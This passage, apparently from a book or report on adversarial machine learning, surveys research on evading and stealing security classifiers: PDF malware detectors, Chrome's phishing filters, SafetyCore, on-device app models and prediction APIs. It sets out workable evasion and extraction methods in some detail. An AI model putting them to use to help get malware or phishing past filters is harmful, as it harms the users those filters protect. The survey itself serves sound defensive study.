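A leak in September 2025 exposed software closer to a security classifier. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, builds firewalls for internet censorship that use deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic and not just its destination. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages leaked from the company and a partner laboratory. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway.

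A firewall that decides which traffic to block is a classifier, even if engineers wrote its rules by hand. The leaked source code shows its structure. The leak also included configurations from clients' installations, which are similar to parameters because they determine what each installation does. A client can probably change a list of blocked sites much faster than Geedge can rewrite the code that recognizes a type of traffic, so here too knowledge of the structure is likely to stay valid longer. A group of hacktivists released the files, and it isn't clear whether an insider supplied them, so the case is better evidence of how much a leak can reveal about a security product than of what insiders do.

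### What a detector can do against an insider

Some systems add a detector, a separate component that flags suspicious inputs whatever category the classifier assigns. In the 2019 review, Miller and colleagues argue that an outsider may well know the classifier, or train a good surrogate for it, but is much less likely to know the detector. Detectors have no standard design, developers can choose among many, and an outsider may have no way to query the one they chose. In a security setting, an attacker would need a well-placed insider's help to learn both components, down to the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. Miller and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a detector to defeat an attacker with that knowledge.

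Their own results look better for the detector than this. They tested a detector on small photographs in ten categories and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the altered image wrong and the detector missed it. An attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector succeeded at most about 13% of the time, compared with about 25% for one who knew both. Beyond a certain point, larger changes didn't help, because they fooled the classifier more often but also made the image easier to detect.

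These percentages understate the value of knowing the detector. An attacker who has copies of both components can test her altered images and send only those that pass. At a success rate of 25%, she needs about four attempts per usable image, and the operator never sees the failures. An attacker who doesn't know the detector can't check in advance, so about 87% of the images she sends will fail. The difference matters less if the attacker needs one particular image to work, such as a photograph of her own face.

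Miller and colleagues therefore want the defense to begin before any input arrives. They recommend telling employees only what they need to know for their work, and watching for suspicious behavior by those with access to sensitive parts of the system. For a classifier with a detector, this could mean that separate teams build the two and few people can read the parameters of both.

OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects besides their own, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the models' parameters. If so, an ordinary programmer there could leak a good deal about the models' structure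 but not a working model.

The same report describes how three researchers from a security firm broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the shared repository. An outsider who takes over an employee's account can see whatever the employee can, so restricting employees' access limits the damage from such break-ins too. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

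Restricting access to files doesn't stop employees from talking about what they know. In October 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that OpenAI had let go two safety researchers and a program manager who allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside group that tests AI. There is no sign that they shared any parameters.

### Choosing the defense at random

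Miller and colleagues also argue that even an insider can't have complete knowledge if the system makes random choices while it runs. Their example is a system that picks one of several defenses at random for each input. Unlike the key in Gmail, the choice doesn't exist until the input arrives, so no employee can leak it beforehand. The attacker can no longer be sure from a private test that her input will work. They add that she can try repeatedly, so the random choice makes the attack more laborious but doesn't rule it out.

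A short calculation shows how much more laborious. Suppose there are k defenses, all equally likely, and the attacker has an input that beats exactly one of them. Each try succeeds with probability 1/k. The chance that n tries in a row all fail is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

| Number of defenses (k) | Success on one try | Within 3 tries | Within 10 tries | Tries needed for a 90% chance |
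|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 49% | 89% | 11 |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 65% | 22 |
| 20 | 5% | 14% | 40% | 45 |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 230 |

A lock that has ten defenses and shuts down after three failures would stop the attacker about three times in four. A spam filter with the same defenses would hardly slow her down, because she can send thousands of messages. The number of tries she needs grows only in proportion to the number of defenses, and building even twenty good ones would be a lot of work. A cryptographic key is far more effective because each added bit doubles the number of possibilities.

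The calculation also assumes that her input beats only one defense. An insider who knows all ten can look for an input that beats several, much as the attackers of Magika looked for changes that fooled many surrogates at once. An input that beats eight of the ten has an 80% chance of succeeding on the first try, and if it beats all ten, choosing a defense at random gives no protection. So the defenses have to fail on different inputs, and their designers would have to test whether they do.

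The operator could instead run all ten detectors on every input and reject anything that even one of them flags. An input that beats only one detector would never get through, however often the attacker sent it. But false alarms would increase: if each detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, and they make their mistakes independently, the ten together wrongly flag almost 10%. Choosing one detector at random keeps the rate at 1% and takes less computing, but lets the attacker resend an input until the operator happens to choose a detector it beats.

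Miller and colleagues suggest using the computer's clock as the source of randomness, but an insider who knows how the program uses the clock might time her input to get the defense she wants. A cryptographic random number generator would prevent that. It wouldn't stop an employee who can change the running software, since she could make the program choose the same defense every time.

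## PDFrate: evasion with partial knowledge from public sources

An attacker without an insider's help or a leaked copy of a classifier can still read what its makers have published. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov measured how well an attacker could evade a classifier using only such information. They noted that most successful attacks in earlier research assumed full knowledge of the trained classifier, and that this assumption rarely holds for systems in use. Miller and colleagues made much the same complaint three years later.

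The target was PDFrate, a website where anyone could submit a PDF file and get a score from 0 to 100% for how likely it was to be malicious. PDFrate computed 202 features of the file, such as its size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. It passed them to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply simple tests to the features and then vote. The forest had 1,000 trees, and the score was the share that voted "malicious."

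### What was public

Smutz and Stavrou, the researchers who developed PDFrate, published their method as researchers normally do. They named the algorithm, the software package and its main settings, and described 135 of the 202 features. They trained one version of the classifier on 10,000 files from Contagio, a collection that malware researchers share, and posted a list identifying every file. Šrndić and Laskov found all but one of the files.

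The developers had not published the other 67 features, the trained trees, or a score above which users should treat a file as malicious. The website also ran two other classifiers, trained on files that Šrndić and Laskov couldn't obtain, so they attacked only the one trained on Contagio.

The parameters were therefore secret, but most of the information used to produce them was public. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code for the 135 known features, trained a random forest on the Contagio files, and got scores similar to the website's. Huang and colleagues had warned of this possibility in 2011.

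PDFrate was an unusually easy target. Its academic developers had good reason to publish their work, unlike the operators Miller and colleagues had in mind. Šrndić and Laskov concede that better-known malware detectors use features that are secret or much harder to control. PDFrate's developers also didn't retrain it regularly, so what an attacker learned about it stayed true.

Attackers also can't always change the features they know. Of the 135 known features, Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 freely and only increase another 33, by adding content that PDF readers ignore. The features also affect one another, so a finished file rarely had exactly the values they had planned. For example, a longer author name makes the file larger, which shifts the relative position of other items.

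### Four attackers

Šrndić and Laskov compared four attackers who all know the 135 features but differ in whether they have the Contagio training files and whether they know the algorithm. An attacker without the training files collects substitutes, taking malicious PDFs from VirusTotal and legitimate ones from Google searches. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm trains a surrogate using a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side.

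The study tested two attacks. In the mimicry attack, the attacker gives her file the feature values of a legitimate PDF, repeats this with 30 different legitimate PDFs, and submits the version that scores lowest on her surrogate classifier. In the gradient attack, she uses the gradient of the surrogate's score to choose feature changes that lower it, while staying close to the feature values of known legitimate files. The gradient attack requires a score that changes smoothly. A random forest's score jumps as trees change their votes, so only attackers whose surrogate was a support vector machine could use this attack.

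Each attacker started from the same 100 malicious files. All of them were in PDFrate's training data, and PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. The table shows the median score after each attack.

| What the attacker knows | Mimicry | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 42% | 34% |
| Features and algorithm | 37% | not possible |
| Features and training data | between 28% and 42% | 29% |
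| Features, algorithm and training data | 28% | not possible |

(Šrndić and Laskov plot the median for mimicry with features and training data but don't state it, so the table gives the range it falls in.)

The attacker who knew only the features lowered the median by about 66 points with the gradient attack, and the best-informed attacker lowered it by 72. In the mimicry attacks, knowing the algorithm lowered the median by 5 more points, and also having the training data lowered it by another 9. The choice of attack mattered about as much as this extra knowledge. An attacker who knew the algorithm and used mimicry did slightly worse than one who didn't know it and used gradients.

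Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features contributed most and knowledge of the training data came second. Their results directly support ranking the training data second, but ranking the features first is an inference, because all four attackers knew the features. Šrndić and Laskov left the case of an attacker who doesn't know the features for later work because they knew of no good method for such an attacker.

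The training data also helped the attacker predict PDFrate's scores. When she knew the algorithm but had only substitute training files, her own copy of the classifier gave her files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. With the real training files, the medians were 29% on her copy and 28% on PDFrate. An attacker who has the training data can therefore tell in advance whether a file is likely to get through.

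An altered file evades PDFrate only if its score falls below the threshold the users have chosen. If they had treated every file above 50% as malicious, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every test except mimicry with the features alone. A threshold of 20% would have caught at least half of the altered files in every test. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) reports that, according to PDFrate's developers, any threshold between 20% and 80% gave about the same accuracy on ordinary files. Catching nearly all of the altered files would have meant more false alarms, since Šrndić and Laskov report a false-alarm rate of 7% under the best-informed attack.

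### A surrogate from 100 files

The gradient attack came from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013), an earlier study that Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote. The study compared an attacker who knew everything about a PDF classifier with one who knew only its features and its type. The classifier, trained on 500 files, counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The second attacker had 100 files of her own and could have the classifier label them. Both attackers could add keywords but not remove any, because removing part of a PDF can break it.

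With full knowledge, the attacker almost always got past a linear classifier by adding five to ten keywords. The attacker with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often. She didn't need the classifier's labels, because the classifier labeled nearly all of her files correctly and the true labels worked about as well.

Neural networks were harder to evade, even for the attacker who knew their parameters, because their scores hardly change far from the decision boundary, so the gradient there gives no useful direction. The attack worked much better once the researchers added the pull toward legitimate files that Šrndić and Laskov later used.

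The small gap between the two attackers probably makes the one with limited knowledge look more effective than she would be in practice. Her 100 files came from the same collection as the classifier's training data, and a real attacker may not have files that similar. In the PDFrate study, a support vector machine trained on the substitute files classified 99.5% of files of that kind correctly but only 61% of the Contagio files. Even so, the attack built on it brought PDFrate's median score down to 34%. An attacker can evidently learn roughly how to change a file from a surrogate that copies the target poorly.

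### Scores in place of features

The attacker in Xu and colleagues' study knows much less about the features. She has only a rough idea that the classifier examines the file's structure, but she learns the exact score of every version she submits. Her program makes random changes to a malicious PDF and runs each version in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to check that the malware still works. It keeps the promising versions and continues changing them until one scores as legitimate.

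They tried this on 500 malicious PDFs, and every one evaded both PDFrate and Hidost, a classifier that Šrndić and Laskov had designed to resist evasion. Hidost records which structural elements a PDF contains. Its designers had reported that the strongest mimicry attack they could conceive made it miss only two more files out of 5,000.

Xu and colleagues didn't want to burden the PDFrate website with thousands of automatic submissions, so they ran this experiment on the copy that Šrndić and Laskov had built. On one desktop computer, the search took just under six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. The PDFrate search averaged 16 minutes per file. The sandbox could test about 1,000 versions an hour, so a typical file needed up to about 270 versions.

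An attacker without her own copy would have to send all of these versions to the website, and the experiment assumes that the operator wouldn't react. Xu and colleagues also accept that their method might fail if the operator hid the scores or added random noise to them. PDFrate reported the exact percentage of trees that voted against a file, which Šrndić and Laskov thought was far more detail than its users needed.

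But hiding PDFrate's scores might not have been enough. For 388 of the 500 files, a version made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, so an attacker with a copy of Hidost could have prepared most of her files without submitting anything to PDFrate. Versions made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. To evade Hidost, she has to change the file's structure, which also alters many of the things PDFrate counts. The changes that evade PDFrate mostly leave Hidost's features as they were.

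### What recent experiments add

All three studies are dated. They tested small classifiers trained on at most 10,000 files, and both malware and its detectors have changed since. But researchers kept using the method of varying the attacker's knowledge step by step. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), for example, compares five attackers on Android malware, ordered by how much they know.

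Researchers continued to assume that the attacker knows the features. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) notes that surrogates in the earlier malware studies it discusses used the same features as the target, but usually had less training data or a different design. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who are also wrong about the features.

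They trained Android malware detectors of seven designs, with three feature sets and data from two different years. Their attacker has a surrogate detector and uses it to train a program to choose which pieces of harmless code to add to a malicious app and when to submit the result. The target returns only "malicious" or "benign," and the attacker may submit each app up to 20 times. Even when the surrogate matches the target in design, features and year, the two were trained on different apps.

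For comparison, McFadden and colleagues also took apps that had already fooled the surrogate and sent them to the target without adapting them. The table shows how often each approach succeeded.

| How the surrogate differs from the target | Up to 20 submissions | Prepared on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Different training apps only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Different training year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
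| Different design | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Different features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Different design, features and year | 73.0% | 41.3% |

An attacker who could submit repeatedly lost about 18 points by having the wrong features and 9 by having the wrong design. This comparison, which Šrndić and Laskov's experiment lacked, supports their ranking. For apps prepared in advance, the losses were nearly equal, at 17 points for the wrong features and 15 for the wrong design.

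The attacker with the wrong feature set still had many of the right features, because the three feature sets overlap heavily and one is a subset of another. She had in effect guessed a plausible set from the research literature. An attacker with no idea what the detector examines might do much worse.

Feedback helped the attacker more than any of these components. With a well-matched surrogate, submitting repeatedly raised the success rate by 37 points and took fewer than four submissions per app on average. Attackers who could submit repeatedly succeeded 73.0% of the time even when their surrogate had the wrong design, features and year, compared with 59.4% for attackers who had a matching surrogate but could not submit repeatedly. An operator who keeps the features secret but lets anyone test files freely may therefore be protecting the information that is less useful to attackers.

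These rates depend on how the researchers set up the test. They built all the detectors themselves, and the results apply to the particular collection of harmless code the attacker could add. The rates also depend on the definition of malware. When the researchers required four of VirusTotal's antivirus engines, rather than two, to flag an app before counting it as malware, the average success rate over all combinations of surrogate and target rose from 78.8% to 94.1%.

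A smaller experiment also attacked an unknown random forest through a smooth surrogate. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the forest's outputs for Windows programs, then used the network to craft altered inputs. In the attack's best result, the forest misclassified 52.9% of these inputs. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because the forest already misclassified about 12% of unaltered inputs. The researchers also changed only lists of 30 feature values and didn't produce working programs, so the result is weak evidence about real malware.

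Their simpler attack, which takes a single step along the gradient, had a best result of 45.2% and transferred better than one that takes ten smaller steps. They suggest that the longer attack overfits the surrogate. If so, an attacker with partial knowledge gains little by perfecting her attack on a surrogate that only roughly matches the target.

### Preparing for the wrong attack

Defenders have incomplete knowledge too, since they have to guess what an attacker will do. PDFrate's developers had expected evasion attempts, and imagined an attacker who knows the typical values of the six most important features in legitimate files and gives her own file random values in the same range. They prepared with adversarial training, altering some of the malicious examples in this way, and in their tests the classifier then recognized such files.

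Šrndić and Laskov didn't know whether the website used this defense, so they reproduced it on their own copy. It worked against the attack the developers had anticipated, but the classifier's accuracy fell below 10% against the best-informed mimicry attack. When Šrndić and Laskov trained the classifier on examples of mimicry instead, it could resist mimicry again.

The attack that PDFrate's developers anticipated was also mostly theoretical. They had simulated it by changing the feature values directly. When Šrndić and Laskov tried it on actual PDF files, it had little effect beyond the first one or two features. They could change only five of the ten most important features, and each change also altered other features. PDFrate's developers had overestimated the attacker's control over her files and left out a simpler attack that worked.

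McFadden and colleagues found a similar weakness in a much more thorough defense. They trained detectors over 15 rounds against an attacker who knew everything about the detector but could use only half of the available pieces of code. That attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time. With the same knowledge but all of the pieces, she succeeded 91.3% of the time.

They recommend continuing this training as attackers find new ways to change their apps. In a three-year simulation, detectors updated monthly with new malware and altered versions of it kept the attackers' success below 1%. But those attackers kept using the strategy they had learned at the start instead of adapting to the updates.

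## Chrome's phishing filter: a secret classifier on the user's computer

Attackers had to imitate PDFrate because the real classifier ran on someone else's server. When a company installs a classifier on its users' computers, an attacker receives the real one like any other user. She doesn't need an insider or a leaked file, even if the company has published nothing about the classifier.

Google's Chrome browser contains a classifier of this kind. It looks for phishing pages, which imitate the login page of a bank or another company to steal passwords. Chrome checks the address of each page against a blacklist of known phishing sites, but new sites aren't on the list yet, so the classifier also examines the page itself. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues showed how much an attacker could learn from her own copy of the classifier. Like Miller and colleagues,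 they criticized studies that assume perfect knowledge, but they considered a similar assumption reasonable for a classifier on the user's own computer.

### Known weights, hidden features

The filter worked much like the two-word spam filter, but with 2,130 rules. Each rule had a weight and, apart from the first, between one and four features, such as a phrase in the text or a link to a particular site. For each page, Chrome computed

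x = w₁ + the sum over all other rules of (weight × product of the rule's feature values)

A feature's value was between 0 and 1, and it was 0 if the page lacked the feature, so a rule with several features counted only if the page had all of them. Chrome then converted x into a score between 0 and 1,

score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

and treated the page as suspicious if the score was at least 0.5, which happens when x is zero or more.

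While Chrome was running, the computer's memory held the weights as ordinary numbers. Google had hidden the features with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that is impractical to turn back into the text. The same text always produces the same string, so Chrome could hash the words on a page and look for matches without storing the feature words.

An attacker who inspected Chrome could read every weight but couldn't see what most of them referred to. She might learn that a feature added 2.52 to x, for example, without knowing whether it was a word, a link or part of an address. PDFrate's attackers, by contrast, knew many of the features but not the parameters.

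However, an attacker can hash words too. Liang and colleagues hashed large numbers of phrases and web addresses and compared the results with Chrome's list. They recovered 801 of the 995 features they had to guess, and learned another 14 from the program itself. They then knew all the features of 1,807 rules (84.8%), some features of 196 (9.2%), and no features of 127 (6.0%).

Hashing protects a phishing filter's features less well than a long random password, because the features have to match what appears on real pages and so are easier to guess. Liang and colleagues concluded that Google couldn't make guessing hard enough by using longer phrases. An attacker doesn't have to try every combination of five words if she can collect suitable pages and try the phrases that occur on them.

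### A hundred phishing pages

To test how much this knowledge helped an attacker, Liang and colleagues first added features with negative weights to 100 recent phishing pages. In a separate test, they removed features with positive weights from the same pages. All 100 pages got past the filter both times. When the researchers added only features of the page's code, such as links, a page needed 2.2 of them on average to get past the filter, and never more than six.

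One page that imitated Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986, which corresponds to an x of about 6.6. Adding six phrases reduced the score to 0.2784, or an x of about −1.0. Each phrase therefore lowered x by about 1.25 on average, and the attacker could have predicted the result from the weights.

Liang and colleagues argue that a phisher who knows which phrases to add can disguise a page from Chrome's filter without making it less useful or less convincing, because the phisher can make those phrases invisible to visitors. They were replying to Google's developers, who had argued that a phisher couldn't do this with their server-side classifier.

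By studying the classifier on her own computer, an attacker could also avoid a second one on Google's servers that she could not inspect. Chrome reported a page's address to Google only if the page scored at least 0.5, and Google's servers then decided whether Chrome should block it.

### Weights that change every day

Liang and colleagues don't report any response from Google. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google retrained the filter daily on data from the previous three months. Retraining would soon have made the weights in a leaked copy outdated, but an attacker who uses Chrome receives the new weights too. The rules seem to have changed much less, since Lei and colleagues also count 2,130 of them.

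The researchers compared three attackers. The first knew the rules and their weights, and the second knew only the rules. The third knew neither but could see the exact score of every version of her page. All three evaded the filter with every page they tried, and preparing a page took less than a second on average. Because they all succeeded every time, the experiment can't show how much the first attacker's extra knowledge helped. It does show that an attacker didn't need the rules or weights if she had a copy of the filter to test her pages on.

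Up to 81% of the pages altered to evade Google's filter also evaded TrafficLight, a browser extension from the security company Bitdefender. The researchers didn't know how TrafficLight works, and Bitdefender had published nothing about its design.

Lei and colleagues propose a defense that doesn't require a secret classifier. Their program, Pelican, compares the structure of each new page with that of recently detected phishing pages, because an attacker who alters a page usually keeps most of it. In their test, Pelican detected all 915 pages that they had altered to evade Google's filter, but an attacker who expected Pelican might change more of the structure. Pelican also can't recognize a page unless the filter has already caught an earlier version.

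### A neural network in the browser

Google later added a second classifier to Chrome, a neural network that examines a picture of the page. In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues tested both classifiers in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. They found that the evasion method published in 2016 still worked on the older one, and they concentrated on the new one.

The network has 55 hidden layers, but its file is only about three megabytes. Chrome shrinks a screenshot of the page to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again, and passes it to the network, which gives one score for legitimate pages and 18 for different kinds of phishing. Google had hashed the names of the 18 kinds. The researchers guessed from the results on known phishing pages that each kind stands for a company phishers often imitate, such as Netflix or Microsoft. The attacker didn't need the names and only had to lower whichever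 phishing score was highest.

Miao and colleagues extracted the network from a running copy of Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. Its parameters were rounded, like those of the leaked Mistral model. Miao and colleagues couldn't compute gradients in the network's original format, so they rebuilt it in one that allowed this. On 20 test pages, the original and rebuilt networks classified the same ones as phishing.

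They then made small changes to the appearance of 135 phishing pages that the network had detected, and all 135 evaded it. Preparing a page took an average of less than 11 minutes on an ordinary computer. Only 20 of the pages also had to evade the older filter. The researchers ran the test on their own server with a slightly modified copy of Chromium, so the test doesn't measure how long such a page would last on the internet, where people can report it and Google can add it to the blacklist.

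The changes were hard to see. In a test, 23 computer science students found the altered areas in 34% of the altered pages and reported alterations in 33% of the unaltered pages.

Miao and colleagues also tried two simple defenses. After they trained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it detected the other 85. When they instead smoothed the screenshots to remove small irregularities, the original network detected 92 of the 135. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the researchers had prepared all the pages to fool the undefended network. If Google shipped an improved network, attackers would receive it with the next update and could use it to prepare new pages.

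Google may have changed the filter since 2023, so these success rates don't necessarily apply to the current version of Chrome. But as long as the browser classifies pages on the user's computer, the attacker can study the classifier there.

### Models inside phone apps

Google also installs a classifier on Android phones as part of SafetyCore, a service it introduced in November 2024. The classifier checks pictures for nudity, and the Google Messages app blurs those that the classifier flags. It runs on the phone so that users' pictures don't have to leave it. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the model on a phone as an ordinary unencrypted file and used its parameters to alter images so that it misclassified them. Someone who wants to send an unwanted picture can therefore use the model on their own phone to alter the picture so that it isn't flagged,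 without access to the recipient's phone.

Many other apps contain models that anyone can copy. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) didn't encrypt their models at all. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where 26% of the apps with models used it, compared with 66% in one of the two Chinese stores.

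Sun and colleagues then ran apps with encrypted models and tried to copy the models from memory. They report that this worked for 66% of the protected apps, and that the 18 different models they extracted were used in 347 apps, or 43% of all the apps with protected models. The 66% probably refers only to the apps they ran, so 43% is the safer estimate for the whole collection. They deliberately used simple methods, and a more skilled attacker might have extracted more.

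Many developers buy their models from the same suppliers, so an attacker who extracts a few models could expose hundreds of apps. One encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the phone's camera, was in 81 apps. An attacker who extracts it from the least protected app also has the model used in the other 80.

Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the model on a server, and 1,341 of the apps did so. But Sun and colleagues found no security-critical uses among them. Apps mostly used servers for tasks such as speech recognition. They ran security-critical functions such as face recognition on the phone, where the model can respond immediately but attackers can also study it.

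More recent work suggests that many models are still easy to copy, but encryption makes it somewhat harder. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Taking models directly from app files worked for about 49% of them. Methods that read a phone's memory or measure its physical behavior worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. In a small trial, *THEMIS* (2025) found that an earlier tool for copying models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted ones. Sometimes the copy lacked information about what inputs the model expected, and sometimes the app decrypted the model in a way the tool didn't recognize.

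These failures came from automatic tools that have to work on many different apps. Someone who wants to evade one particular classifier can adapt her method to it and keep trying. The failure rate of one half is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to copy models in bulk than of how safe any single model is.

### What encryption and secure hardware protect

Encryption protects a model while it is stored on the phone or on its way there, but the app has to decrypt the model and load it into memory to use it. The phone's owner can take full control of the phone and read that memory. Guyomard and colleagues point out that most apps run their models with one of a few standard programs, many of them open source, so an attacker knows roughly where in the process the decrypted model will appear. Sun and colleagues could copy models from memory even when developers had encrypted them several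 times or had encrypted the surrounding code as well.

The key in front of Gmail's file-type classifier doesn't have this weakness, because the key and the network both stay on Google's servers. If Google put the same keyed network into Chrome, it would have to include the key.

Secure hardware is meant to protect the model while it runs. Many phone processors have a trusted execution environment, a separate area whose memory the rest of the phone can't read, even if the owner has taken control of the operating system. A model decrypted and run entirely inside this area would never appear in ordinary memory.

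Speed is the main obstacle to running a model in the secure area. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models used the phone's graphics processor to run them faster, and that programs inside the secure area couldn't use it easily or efficiently. They concluded that running whole models there wasn't practical. A developer could put only the most sensitive part of a model in the secure area, but the attacker could then read the rest. If the developer had started from a public model, the attacker might also be able to train a replacement for the hidden part. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses for AI on mobile devices, cites work on protecting models in secure hardware from attackers who already have a pre-trained model. It also cites an attack that extracts models by measuring a device's power use, which suggests that closing off the memory may not be enough.

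| Where the model is | Stored file | Parameters in use | Answers to inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device, unencrypted | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| On the device, encrypted | protected | exposed | exposed |
| On the device, entirely in secure hardware | protected | mostly protected | exposed |
| On the maker's server | out of reach | out of reach | exposed, but the maker can limit queries |

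Protection on the device can't hide the model's answers, because the app needs them. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a tool called DeMistify could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps by making each app run its own model on new inputs. An attacker who does this may never see the parameters, but she can test as many inputs as she likes on her own phone, where the maker can't easily count them or notice anything unusual. Lei and colleagues' third attacker needed only this kind of access, as long as it included the exact scores.

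## Prediction services: recovering a classifier by querying it

Outsiders see only the answers of a classifier that runs on its maker's server, and some companies sell those answers. A customer of a prediction service uploads data, and the service trains a classifier on it. The customer can then send the classifier new inputs or, on some services, charge other people to do so. The parameters may never leave the service's computers, but Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a user could often work them out from the answers. Researchers call this model extraction. It gives an attacker who had only black-box access nearly full knowledge of the classifier. She can then test her inputs on the copy, where the operator doesn't see her failed attempts.

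### Three parameters from three answers

Take a classifier with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.5. It computes

z = 2·x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

and converts z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), as Chrome's phishing filter does. This kind of classifier is called logistic regression. The attacker knows the kind but not the three numbers, so she submits three inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds |
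|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), convert each probability back to z. For the first input both features are zero, so z is the constant, 0.5. The second input adds the first weight to the constant, so that weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The third adds the second weight instead, which is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and she now has the whole classifier. The table rounds the log-odds. From the three-decimal probabilities she would get 0.498, 2.000 and −0.996, which is close enough for almost any purpose.

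A classifier with d features has d + 1 unknowns: d weights and a constant. Each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in those unknowns, so she needs d + 1 answers, from inputs chosen so that no equation follows from the others. If she had skipped the third input above, for example, the second weight could have been anything. The number of queries she needs doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic classifiers they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

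### Amazon and BigML

They then attacked two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and BigML. Each of the four copies in the table agreed with its original on all tested inputs.

| Service | Type of classifier | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Income records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
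| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 11 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

The digit classifier had 64 features and ten categories. Each category had one weight per feature plus a constant, which makes 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns. The 650 queries cost seven cents at Amazon's prices.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a size is above 40, and has no weights to solve for. Each path through the tests ends in a category and a confidence score. BigML reported this score to five decimal places, so the score often identified the path. An attacker can find where the tree splits by changing one feature at a time and seeing when the score changes. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and returned the result from the point where the tree could go no further. The researchers could therefore rebuild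 the tree from the top by starting with an empty input and filling in features one by one. For the credit classifier, this reduced the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150.

These results are less alarming for security products than the perfect scores suggest. The researchers attacked only classifiers in their own accounts. They also began with more than black-box access, because the services told users a classifier's type and which features it took. The maker of a malware detector has no reason to publish its features. Amazon's documentation left out some of the processing between the input and the classifier, so the researchers guessed the missing steps and checked each guess by seeing whether the resulting copy matched the original.

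A spam classifier from BigML's public gallery was harder to recover. Many paths through its tree shared a score, so a score didn't always identify a single path. In a simulation on a downloaded copy, the researchers needed 21,808 queries to build a tree that agreed with the original on 99.7% of test emails.

### Answers without scores

The obvious defense is to return only the category, or label. The attacker then learns which side of the boundary an input is on, but not how far it is from the boundary, which she could work out from a probability. In the two-feature example, she would learn only that (0, 0) and (1, 0) are on one side and (0, 1) is on the other, which is true of countless classifiers.

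She can still find the boundary by binary search. The label changes somewhere between (0, 0) and (0, 1), so she tries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the change must lie, and repeats. Ten steps locate the crossing, at (0, 0.5), to within a thousandth. A second search, from (0, 0) toward (−1, 0), finds another crossing at (−0.25, 0), and the two points determine the straight line. This takes a little over 20 queries instead of three. She also recovers the weights only up to a common factor, since doubling all three parameters changes no labels, but evasion only requires knowing where the boundary is.

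The attacker needs more crossings when there are more features, and each crossing requires another search. The table shows the average number of queries Tramèr and colleagues needed and the agreement they reached.

| Type of classifier | With scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two categories | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) or 2,050 (near-exact) |
| Logistic regression, several categories | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
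| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

Neural networks are harder to recover, even when the service returns scores. They have more parameters, and the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to search for a solution and may find only an approximate one. The boundary also bends, so a few points on it reveal little about the rest. The networks in this test had a single hidden layer of 20 units, making them much smaller than Chrome's, which has 55 hidden layers.

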